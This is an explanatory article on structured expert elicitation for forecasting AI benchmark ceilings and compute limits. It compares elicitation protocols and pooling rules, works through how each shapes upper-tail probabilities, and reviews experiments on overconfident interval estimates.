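# Structured expert elicitation for forecasting AI capability ceilings and compute limits

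## What structured elicitation is, and what kinds of ceiling it is asked about

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting numerical judgements from several experts, recording how uncertain each expert is, and combining the judgements into one forecast. Regulators and researchers use it in food safety, nuclear safety, health economics and conservation, and AI researchers have recently started using it too. Some of the AI questions concern upper limits, such as how high scores on a test can go or how large a training run the supply of power and chips will permit. Limits are awkward to ask about, partly because people use the word "limit" to mean several different things.

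### Why anyone asks experts

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe elicitation as a tool for making important decisions when data are absent or uninformative. They do not want it to replace measurements that people could make. They call a protocol structured only if its organisers consult more than one expert, avoid free round-table discussion, and ask questions whose answers could in principle be checked. Questions about ceilings tend not to meet the last condition.

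Structured elicitation is meant to reduce common errors in casual judgement, which O'Hagan (2019) reviews in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. One is anchoring, where people's estimates stay too close to a number they have already seen. For example, an AI researcher who has just looked up the record score on a coding test may then estimate a ceiling too close to that record. People also rely on evidence that comes easily to mind, and the ranges they give are often too narrow.

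But no procedure can supply knowledge that the panel lacks. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, advise health-care bodies to consider carefully whether to use elicitation when experts know too little to narrow the range of plausible values, as with infection rates for a new virus. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* similarly distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make an informed prediction from topics on which nobody does. It isn't obvious which group AI ceilings belong to. Grid engineers know a good deal about how much power a site can get by 2030, and people who check answer keys know how many answers are wrong. It is much less clear whether anyone has real expertise in predicting the year when a given test will stop being useful.

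### What an expert hands over

The expert gives a probability distribution, usually as a few percentiles. Suppose the question is how large the largest AI training run completed by the end of 2030 will be, where size is the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. An expert might answer 10²⁸ FLOP for the 5th percentile, 10²⁹ for the median (50th percentile), and 10³⁰ for the 95th (these figures are invented). She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10²⁸, a 50% chance that it is above 10²⁹, and a 5% chance that it is above 10³⁰. The interval from her 5th to her 95th percentile is her 90% range.

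O'Hagan thinks it unwise to rely on the 5th and 95th percentiles, because people hardly distinguish a value they are 95% sure of from one they are almost certain of. He prefers quartiles, which cut the distribution into four equally likely parts. Quartiles may be easier to judge, but they are a problem for questions about ceilings because they leave a quarter of the probability above the highest number the expert gives. The analyst then has to choose a curve to fill in the rest.

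That choice can itself impose a limit. In a workshop that O'Hagan ran on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK, the fitted curve gave zero probability to the rate falling by more than 2%. He pointed this out, and the experts accepted the curve as close enough, even though the hard limit might not have been realistic. The limit mattered little there, but in a forecast of a ceiling, a hard limit at the upper end of the curve would be the quantity being forecast.

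### Ways to run a panel

The simplest method is a one-shot survey, in which each expert fills in a questionnaire alone and the organisers usually average the answers with equal weights, as Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in an OECD chapter on judging what AI systems can do. A survey is cheap and can include hundreds of experts, but they don't learn what the others know.

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates in rounds. Between rounds, the organisers circulate a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each expert may revise. Dalkey and Helmer set out the method in 1963, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on running such panels with language models. Many versions continue until the answers converge, but the European Food Safety Authority's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages any estimates that still differ.

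The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a Delphi variant with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, says the discussion should clarify the questions and bring out evidence, but need not produce agreement. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess. In the four-step form, they also state how confident they are in the range. AI researchers have adopted the protocol. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to successfully develop and deploy malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative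 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) prescribes the same steps for estimating the numbers in a larger risk model.

The Sheffield framework, SHELF, also starts with private judgements, but the experts then meet with a facilitator and agree on a single distribution. This distribution should represent what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing their discussion, so the experts don't have to reach the same view themselves.

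In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. The calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers already know the answers or soon will. Experts who score better on these questions get more weight in the final average. The experts don't have to talk to each other.

Every method except SHELF normally combines the experts' judgments arithmetically, in one of two main ways. A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each value. Quantile averaging separately averages their 5th percentiles, their medians, their 95th percentiles, and so on. The two can give distributions with quite different upper ends.

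Nobody has shown that one of these protocols works better than the others. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares them, and Soares and colleagues find little or no empirical evidence for choosing between them. Soares and colleagues also warn that methods which aim at consensus may produce artificially narrow ranges. Baret and colleagues had a good reason to want consensus anyway, because their panels were rating what AI systems could already do, which ought to be knowable. When experts forecast a future limit, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty the forecast should convey, so a procedure that pushes them to agree loses information.

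### Four kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is the highest value that a quantity can reach. In AI forecasting the word covers at least four things.

The scale maximum is the ceiling set by the scale's definition. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, and no system can get more than 100% of them right, so identifying this ceiling doesn't require a panel of experts.

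The effective ceiling is the highest score a flawless solver could get on a benchmark, given its wrong answer keys and faulty tests. If 30 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark have tests that reject correct programs, a flawless programmer scores 94%. A model could score higher by memorising the wrong answers, so a higher score would be grounds for suspicion. Saturation is the point at which the best scores are so close to the effective ceiling that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between systems.

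The feasible limit is the most that money, power, chips and time allow by a given date, such as the largest training run that any company could complete by the end of 2030. It depends on the date and on how much someone is prepared to spend.

The physical limit is the most that the laws of physics allow for a specified kind of device. For instance, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which caps computation per joule on chips that erase bits as they work, as today's chips do. The kind of device has to be specified because a chip that computed reversibly could get below that minimum.

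Ordinary questions mix different kinds of ceiling. For example, suppose two experts are asked "when will this benchmark saturate?" One assumes the effective ceiling is about 99%, would call the benchmark saturated at 97%, and expects that in 2029. The other has read through the answer keys, puts the effective ceiling at 94%, and expects scores of 93% in 2027. Their dates are two years apart, even though they may agree exactly on how fast models are improving. Rewording the question as "when will a model reach 97%?" doesn't solve this, because the second expert would have to answer "never", which can't be sensibly averaged with 2029. If progress also depends on larger training runs, the answer depends on the feasible limit on compute too.

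"How much compute is possible?" is a worse question. A physicist may answer with a physical limit and a grid engineer with the feasible limit for 2030, so their numbers can differ by many powers of ten even when the two don't disagree. No observation would settle the question as worded, so it fails the condition that Hanea and colleagues set.

Fixing such a question means naming the kind of ceiling, the date and the unit, and then splitting the quantity into pieces that experts can judge separately, which O'Hagan calls elaboration. The size of a training run, for example, is the number of chips, times the operations per second each chip can do, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. The saturation question splits into where the effective ceiling lies and when the best score will come within, say, two points of it. Splitting is simplest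 when the pieces are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change an expert's view of another. Chips and power are probably not independent, since a company short of one will buy less of the other.

### How forecasts earn a score

A forecast can be scored only after its question has resolved, meaning that the outcome is known. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Hemming and colleagues, for example, expect an expert who is 70% sure of her ranges to be right about seven times in ten. Experts often fall short of this, even when they have measurements. Slides hosted by the National Academies show some recommended values in physics whose confidence intervals missed the present best figure for over two decades.

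Checking calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten independent 90% ranges has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least twice, so a poor result on a short test may be bad luck.

A useful forecaster also needs sharpness, which means giving narrow ranges, because calibration alone is not enough. Someone who answers "between 0 and 100%" for every benchmark score will never be wrong, but her answers are useless. A good forecaster gives the narrowest ranges that still contain the true value as often as she claims.

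The common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will pass some score by December, and it does. Her score on that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If she gives 30% to a second event that does not happen, she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on it, and her Brier score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Organisers often compare them with subject experts to see whether forecasting skill can substitute for knowledge of the field.

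### Why an unknown upper bound is a special case

Past data lie below the ceiling, and they may say very little about where it is. Scores that rise and level off often follow an S-shaped curve such as

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the date at which the curve is halfway up. Well before t₀ this is nearly the same as L·e^(k(t − t₀)), plain exponential growth. If L doubles and t₀ moves later by (ln 2)/k, the early part of the curve barely changes. Early data can therefore pin down the growth rate, but they fit a low ceiling that comes soon about as well as a high one that comes late. An expert with the whole record in front of her still has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, for example by reading the answer keys or by asking what the grid can deliver.

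Forecasts of feasible limits can remain hard to check even after the forecast date. People may well learn how large the largest training run of 2030 was, but they won't know how large it could have been unless someone used all the resources available.

This makes feedback scarce. Hanea and colleagues want calibration questions to have the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking, since they see no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to another. For effective ceilings, organisers can use a fair substitute, which is to ask about older benchmarks whose faulty questions someone has since counted. It is hard to think of a good substitute for questions about the most compute that anyone could muster in 2030. Hemming and colleagues concede that in most cases where people turn to experts, there is no way to check how accurate the judgements were.

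Known bounds are easier to handle than unknown ones. When an adjusted range for a probability runs past 0 or 1, Hemming and colleagues cut it off there. An analyst can do the same at a benchmark's maximum score. But if the effective ceiling is 94%, a cut at 100% leaves probability on scores that even a flawless solver could not reach, and the analyst doesn't know where else to cut.

For many users of a forecast, an error in the upper tail also does more harm than an error in the median. A regulator who sets a compute threshold, or a utility that sizes a grid connection, needs to know how high the true value could be. The expert described earlier had a median for 2030 of 10²⁹ FLOP and a 95th percentile of 10³⁰. A colleague with the same median but a 95th percentile of 10³¹ gives a run above 10³¹ one chance in twenty. The first expert gives it about one chance in two thousand, if her beliefs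 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The scores will barely reflect that hundredfold gap. If the largest run turns out to be 10²⁹, both experts' ranges contain it, and the first expert scores better because her range is narrower. On the yes-or-no question of whether a run will pass 10³¹, if none does, the colleague's Brier score is 0.0025 and the first expert's is practically zero, a difference too small to notice among scores on ordinary questions. Even if a run does pass 10³¹, their scores are about 0.90 and 1.00, a small advantage for the colleague, who thought the event a hundred times likelier.

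## Theory: how the rule for combining estimates shapes the upper tail

The rule an analyst uses to average a panel's answers can change the estimated probability of a very large training run by a factor of more than a hundred.

Suppose an analyst asks two experts for the largest training run that anyone could complete by the end of 2030. Each expert gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the base-10 logarithm of the number of FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The low expert's mean is 28 and the high expert's is 31, so their 90% ranges, 27.2 to 28.8 and 30.2 to 31.8, don't overlap. The analyst has to report one probability that the limit exceeds 10³¹ FLOP, but the low expert puts it at about one in a billion and the high expert puts it at 50%.

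### Three averages of the same two answers

Write F_i(x) for expert i's probability that the true value is at most x, and n for the number of experts. The linear pool with equal weights is

F(x) = (1/n) Σ F_i(x).

At 31 this averages a chance of practically zero with a chance of 50%, so the pool gives 25%.

For quantile averaging, let Q_i(u) be the value below which expert i puts probability u. Then

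Q(u) = (1/n) Σ Q_i(u).

Here the two medians average to 29.5 and the two 95th percentiles to 30.3. Averaging every percentile this way gives another normal distribution, with mean 29.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Since 31 is three standard deviations above the mean, the chance of exceeding it is 0.13%.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies the experts' densities f_i(x) (the heights of their curves at x), takes the nth root, and rescales by a constant c so that the total probability is 1:

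f(x) = c · [f₁(x) · f₂(x) · … · f_n(x)]^(1/n).

For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations this gives exactly the same answer as quantile averaging.

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95th percentile | 31.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Chance of exceeding 10³¹ | 25% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
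| Chance of 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 2.3% | 68% | 68% |

The geometric pool differs from quantile averaging when one expert is more confident than the other. Suppose the high expert widens her standard deviation to 1. Quantile averaging then gives a normal distribution with mean 29.5 and standard deviation 0.75, which has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10³¹. The geometric pool moves closer to the more confident expert, with a mean of 28.6, and puts the chance below 0.01%. The linear pool still puts it at 25%.

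Unequal weights could also reduce the linear pool's probability from 25% to 0.13%, but the analyst would have to give the high expert a weight of about 1 in 370. A panel would be very unlikely to accept that, yet quantile averaging has the same effect on this part of the tail even when no one proposes such a weight.

### What happens to the disagreement

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the gap with a result about variances. If expert i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the linear pool is

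(1/n) Σ σ_i² + (1/n) Σ (μ_i − μ̄)².

The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree. In the example the terms are 0.25 and 2.25, so disagreement accounts for 90% of the linear pool's variance.

Quantile averaging has no second term, and its variance never exceeds the average variance. Suppose someone picks a percentile at random, takes the value at that percentile from each expert's distribution, and averages the values. The result has the quantile-averaged distribution. Its variance depends on the experts' variances and the covariances between their values, and each covariance is at most σ_i σ_j. The variance is therefore at most the square of the average standard deviation, which is at most the average variance. The distance between the means doesn't affect it. If the high expert had said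 40 instead of 31, quantile averaging would still give a standard deviation of 0.5.

The combining rule also affects the shape of the tail. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that when one of two distributions has a heavier upper tail, the linear pool's tail falls off at the same rate as the heavier one. The quantile average has a thinner tail than the heavier distribution, at least when that distribution belongs to a common class that includes the normal. So if one of two experts takes extreme values seriously and the other doesn't, the linear pool keeps the first expert's tail, scaled down by her weight, while quantile averaging makes it thinner.

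### The case for quantile averaging, and Cooke's objection

The extra width of the linear pool can be a fault. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proposed quantile averaging because they expected linear pools to be too wide in many cases. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) supports this with a theorem that a linear pool is too wide if the experts give different distributions, each about as wide as it should be.

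For example, suppose two experts' estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both experts honestly report that standard deviation. The errors partly cancel, so the error of the midpoint has a standard deviation of only 0.35. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 0.5, which is already too cautious, and the linear pool typically gives about 0.61.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also compared the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging beat the linear pool both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. Results from other studies are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, list three studies of electricity prices, in which the linear pool did better twice and quantile averaging once, and a study of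 wave heights in which the two methods did about equally well. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti found in 2017 that quantile averaging did better than the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases. That makes sense if the biases point in opposite directions, since the truth then lies between the experts' forecasts.

But the theoretical argument assumes that the experts are calibrated, and at least one of the two compute experts is almost certainly overconfident. If their errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, their estimates would differ by 3 or more on only about one question in 45,000. The analyst doesn't know which expert is overconfident.

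Cooke objects that quantile averaging turns this sort of disagreement into overconfidence. The averaged distribution puts 68% of its probability between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰, a range to which each expert gave only 2.3%. He also compared the pooling rules on 49 panels that had answered questions with known answers, and quantile averaging was overconfident in more than half of them.

The choice of rule matters much less when the experts' estimates are close together. If their means were 28 and 28.5, the chance of exceeding 10^29.5 would be 1.2% under the linear pool and 0.6% under quantile averaging. Economic forecasters who study the same published statistics may often be this close. I expect experts on a panel about AI ceilings to be further apart.

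When no past data can settle the choice, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing the rule according to why the experts disagree. The linear pool treats their answers as alternative futures, while quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, whose errors should cancel. Suppose the low expert thinks one site must power a whole training run, while the high expert thinks companies will spread it over dozens of sites. The midpoint then describes neither possibility, and the linear pool is the better choice. If both experts used the same engineering model but read the electricity statistics differently, quantile averaging would be reasonable. Disagreements about a feasible limit look more like the dispute over sites, so the linear pool is the safer default for the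 upper tail.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose a panel gives a median of 10²⁸ for 2028 with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, and a median of 10³⁰ for 2032 with a standard deviation of 0.8. An analyst who wants a forecast for 2030 can average the quantiles, which gives a median of 10²⁹ and a standard deviation of 0.6. A linear pool would be a poor choice here because its standard deviation would be about 1.2, larger than that of the 2032 forecast.

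The linear pool averages the experts' cumulative curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Taylor and Meng compromise by averaging along a slanted line in between. They choose its slope by scoring past forecasts, which a panel on ceilings seldom has. Another option is the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports better calibration for the median than for the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated. In the upper tail, though, the median can completely remove a minority's influence. If a third expert joins the panel and agrees with the low expert, the median chance of exceeding 10³¹ is about one in a billion, while the linear pool still gives 17%.

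### Log scale or plain FLOP

Another weakness of quantile averaging for quantities like compute is that the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged on a log scale or in plain FLOP. If two experts give medians of 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, averaging on the log scale gives 10^29.5, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Averaging in plain FLOP gives about 5 × 10³⁰, which is about 16 times as large, because the lower median is negligible beside the higher one.

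The choice of scale changes the tail even more. The plain-FLOP average reaches 10³¹ only when the high expert's percentile reaches about 2 × 10³¹, which she gives a 27% chance of exceeding. Quantile averaging therefore gives a 27% chance of exceeding 10³¹ in plain FLOP, but 0.13% on the log scale. The linear pool gives 25% on both scales, because the probability of exceeding a threshold doesn't depend on the scale. The geometric pool of the two curves is also unaffected. A report that says only that the analyst "averaged the percentiles" therefore omits the scale, which the reader needs to know.

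### Ceilings that nobody on the panel stated

The averaging rule can also determine the forecast's upper limit. Suppose two experts give hard upper limits of 10³⁰ and 10³³, and their ranges overlap below 10³⁰. The linear pool extends to the higher limit, 10³³. The geometric pool stops at 10³⁰ because it multiplies the experts' densities, and one of them is zero above that point. Any one expert can therefore cap the whole panel's forecast. Quantile averaging on the log scale stops at 10^31.5, a limit that neither expert gave.

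Even when no expert gives a hard limit, the analyst may add one while filling in the curve, as O'Hagan did in his workshop. The classical model always adds one. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes how it turns a few percentiles into a full distribution:

1. The analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every percentile from every expert, and the true value if she knows it.
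2. She extends the interval at each end by k% of its width. This is the overshoot, and analysts usually set k at 10.
3. She spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles, and the outer 5% evenly out to the ends of the extended interval. For quantities that span orders of magnitude, she does this on a log scale.

In the two-expert example, the interval runs from 27.18 to 31.82, so a 10% overshoot of its 4.64 width moves the upper end to about 32.3. The combined forecast then gives zero probability to any run above about 2 × 10³² FLOP, although the high expert's bell curve gave such runs about one chance in 200.

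The same procedure adds probability at lower values. It spreads the low expert's top 5% between 28.8 and 32.3, so her chance of exceeding 10³¹ rises from one in a billion to nearly 2%. Raising k from 10 to 100 moves the upper end to about 36.5 and increases the equally weighted pool's chance of exceeding 10³³ from zero to about 3%. A linear pool of the original bell curves gives a chance of about 0.002%.

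Cooke is discussing the experts' weights when he says that k has to be very large to make much difference, and he is probably right about them. He also says that expert judgement constrains the tails poorly, and he chose a measure of information that is insensitive to them. That measure is sensible for weighting experts, but it is a poor reason to trust the end of the interval as a forecast of a ceiling.

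Choosing plain FLOP for the third step would lower the ceiling to about 7 × 10³¹ and put the lower end of the interval below zero. Calibration questions won't reveal any of this, because the analyst knows their true values and the interval always includes them, but the true value for the question of interest can fall outside the interval.

Forecasters in other fields impose limits in much the same way. Taylor and Meng had 23 percentiles for each forecast of weekly Covid deaths, up to the 99th. They set the upper bound as far above the 99th percentile as the 99th was above the 97.5th. When they moved the bound down to the 99th percentile, their scores hardly changed. That is reassuring for forecasts of weekly deaths, but it also means that an analyst can't use such scores to check whether she has put a ceiling in the right place.

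### Curves that respect a bound

Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, since the maximum is known and a poorly chosen curve puts probability above it. Suppose an expert forecasts next year's best score on a benchmark with a 5th percentile of 40%, a median of 70% and a 95th percentile of 95%. If an analyst fits a normal curve centred on 70% with a 90% range as wide as the expert's, the curve has a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points and puts about 3.6% of the probability on scores above 100%.

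The curve's 90% range is 42.5 to 97.5, which also doesn't match the expert's percentiles. A normal distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three percentiles. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review curves that take the expert's percentiles as inputs and so match them exactly.

Matching the percentiles doesn't guarantee a sensible upper end. The Myerson distribution, one of the curves they cover, stretches a normal curve to fit a median and two symmetrical percentiles. When the upper half of the range is narrower than the lower half, it has a finite upper bound at

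q₂ + (q₃ − q₂) / (1 − β), where β = (q₃ − q₂) / (q₂ − q₁),

and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three percentiles in order. For the benchmark expert the bound is 220%, and the curve still puts about 2% above 100%. For a compute expert who gives 27, 29 and 30 on the log scale, the bound is 31. The analyst has then told the world that a run above 10³¹ FLOP is impossible, when all the expert said was that her uncertainty was greater on the low side.

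A bounded curve, such as the bounded Johnson distribution that Perepolkin and colleagues describe, solves the benchmark problem. This distribution takes three percentiles plus a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of 0 and 100%, it matches the expert's estimates of 40%, 70% and 95% and gives about a 1% probability of a score above 99%.

Another remedy is to fit the normal curve to the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score written as a fraction. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the curve can never produce a score above 100%. It can still fit badly. If the curve is centred on this expert's median and matched to the width of her range in log-odds, its 90% range is about 30% to 93%, which misses her 5th percentile by almost ten points. The analyst should convert the fitted percentiles back to scores and show them to the expert.

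For compute, a log scale keeps the size of the run above zero and sets no upper limit. A normal curve fitted the same way to the high expert's percentiles in FLOP, rather than log FLOP, would assign about 31% probability to negative run sizes.

The analyst can't use any of these curves to find an unknown ceiling, because she has to supply the bound before fitting a bounded curve. If she thinks the effective ceiling of the benchmark is 94%, she can't fit a curve with that bound to an expert whose 95th percentile is 95%. This failure is useful because it gives her a reason to ask whether the expert had the scale maximum in mind or has a different view of the answer key. When the effective ceiling is uncertain, she can first ask for a distribution of the ceiling, then for the best score given each plausible ceiling.

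### Extremising

Some forecasters adjust the pooled probability of a yes-or-no event by pushing it away from 50%, which they call extremising. One common formula replaces a pooled probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and one of 30% becomes 16%. The practice has its own literature, including *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

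Whether extremising makes sense depends on how much information the experts share. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing a different, independent piece of evidence. Someone who saw both pieces should be at about 84%, because the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. The average of 70% is too low, and extremising with a = 2 corrects it exactly. If both people read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and 70% is right. Most real panels fall between these two cases, so analysts normally choose a by checking which value would have worked best on resolved questions.

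The adjustment becomes dangerous in the upper tail because it reduces the probabilities of rarer events by a larger proportion. With a = 2, the linear pool's 25% chance of exceeding 10³¹ falls to 10%, a 5% chance falls to 0.28%, and a 1% chance falls to 0.01%. Experts on compute have also probably read the same public figures on chips and power, and if so, extremising counts those figures more than once.

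The formula can even move the estimate in the wrong direction, because it assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose two experts initially gave a run above some very high threshold a 1% chance. Each saw a different piece of evidence and moved up to 5%. Each piece multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so someone who had seen both should put the chance at about 22%. Extremising the experts' average with a = 2 gives 0.28%, which is lower than the 1% they both started from.

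## Experiments on asking for ranges and on calibration training

The pooling rules use the experts' ranges unchanged, but people's ranges are usually far too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that 90% ranges in earlier experiments typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. According to *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, people set their extreme percentiles too close to the middle. Changing the questions and training the people who answer them have both helped to some extent, though mostly on questions quite unlike those about ceilings.

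### How narrow the ranges are

Most of these experiments ask students about things they know little about, such as the length of an elephant's pregnancy. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts do better in their own field, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone answered the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group were experts on one subject and novices on the other. For each question, they gave a low and a high value and aimed to be 90% sure that the truth lay between the two. The researchers told them to expect the truth to fall outside about four of their 40 ranges.

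Half the questions asked for percentages, and on these the ranges contained the truth 41% of the time. Experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The experts knew more, since the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A range with midpoint m and width g contains the true value t only if |t − m| ≤ g/2. If a novice's midpoint is off by 20 percentage points and her range is 30 points wide, she misses, because the range extends only 15 points either side of the midpoint. An expert whose midpoint is off by 10 points and whose range is 15 points wide also misses. If the expert's errors and ranges are always half the size of the novice's, the two have the same hit rate. The expert's ranges are more informative but just as overconfident.

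People may narrow their ranges to be informative. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the wider range includes the sale price. This preference can lead to poor planning when the upper end matters. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a case from Russo and Schoemaker in which a large American manufacturer planned a factory's capacity around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

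The other half of the questions asked for quantities with no set maximum, such as the number of undergraduates. The hit rate on these was 39% overall, 43% for experts and 36% for novices. The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower, so their ranges contained the true answer more often. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for the IT questions, whose answers averaged over 27 billion. They regard this as an exception and didn't pursue it. But these questions are more relevant to compute forecasts, where plausible answers can differ by powers of ten.

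Professionals answering questions closer to their work have done little better. In Russo and Schoemaker's study, managers in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges, and usually only 40% to 60% of these contained the correct answer. Önkal and colleagues asked experts and well-informed novices for 90% ranges on exchange rates a day and a week ahead. Between 40% and 56% of the ranges contained the actual rate, and the experts did no better than the novices.

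Users of forecasts don't seem to expect experts' ranges to miss as often as they do. In McKenzie and colleagues' second experiment, 136 students looked at the percentage questions from the first experiment and guessed how often the experts' ranges had contained the correct answer. They guessed about 75%, but the actual figure was 44%.

### Asking for a range in steps

The wording of a question affects how wide a range people give and how overconfident they are. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave its lower and upper ends separately, each with 90% confidence. Thinking about the upper end on its own may bring to mind reasons why the value could be high. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider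 ranges by asking some people only for a lower bound and others only for an upper bound. They also found less overconfidence when people chose their own confidence level for a range than when the experimenter set it in advance.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* describes the advice to ask for the bounds separately as generally anecdotal. That seems too harsh given these experiments, although they don't show that asking separately works for health-care experts.

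The four-step question from the IDEA protocol combines both ideas. The expert gives the two bounds separately, then her best guess, then her confidence in the range.

The older three-step form, which *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes, asks for a best estimate and two bounds and usually ties the bounds to fixed percentiles. With four steps, each expert's range has its own confidence level, so the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common one. If B is the best guess, U the highest plausible value, C the stated confidence and S the level the analyst wants, the usual formula for the new upper end is

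B + (U − B) × S / C.

The lower end works the same way.

This formula can make the upper tail too thin. Suppose an expert estimates the largest feasible training run of 2030, giving 10²⁸ FLOP as her lowest value, 10²⁹ as her best and 10³⁰ as her highest, and is 60% confident in the range. Stretching the range to 90% on a log scale moves its upper end to 10^30.5. But a bell curve on the same scale with 60% of its probability between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ has its 95th percentile at almost 10³¹. It puts about 10% of its probability above 10^30.5, twice the 5% that should lie above a 90% range.

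The fourth answer also doesn't show whether the expert thinks the true value is more likely to fall above her range or below it. Her remaining 40% might be split evenly, or she might give 35% to values above 10³⁰ and 5% to values below 10²⁸. An organiser who wants to know about a ceiling should also ask the expert for the chance that the true value is above her highest value.

In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question on experts. They ran two studies of infectious disease rates, with 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts, and one of marine invertebrate populations, with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the three studies, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. In the second and third studies, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations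 more than the three-step question did. The confidence interval is 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be large or almost zero.

Advocates of the four-step question also say that experts should consider both extremes before giving a best guess, so that they don't anchor on that guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 people from online panels. One group gave the best guess first and the other gave it last, but the four steps were otherwise the same. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of adult human bones that are in the head. The order significantly affected the accuracy of best guesses in only one of nine tests. It had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the true value.

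Despite that count, guessing last may make best guesses slightly more accurate. The group that guessed last had the smaller average error in all nine comparisons. Assuming the groups were equal in size, pooling the three experiments gives an advantage of about 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5, on an average error of about 21. This would do little to improve a forecast of a ceiling, where the problem is the range.

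The table compares hit rates. Its last column shows how many times as wide the ranges would have had to be for the hit rates to reach the stated level, assuming that all the ranges were equally wide and the errors followed a bell curve.

| Study | People and questions | Stated confidence | Held the truth | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Students and IT professionals, percentages | 90% | 41% | 3.1 times |
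| McKenzie and colleagues | Students and IT professionals, open-ended quantities | 90% | 39% | 3.2 times |
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | Health experts and ecologists, disease rates and animal populations | 80% | 68% | 1.3 times |
| Mandel and colleagues | General public, percentages | 80% | 62% to 67% | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

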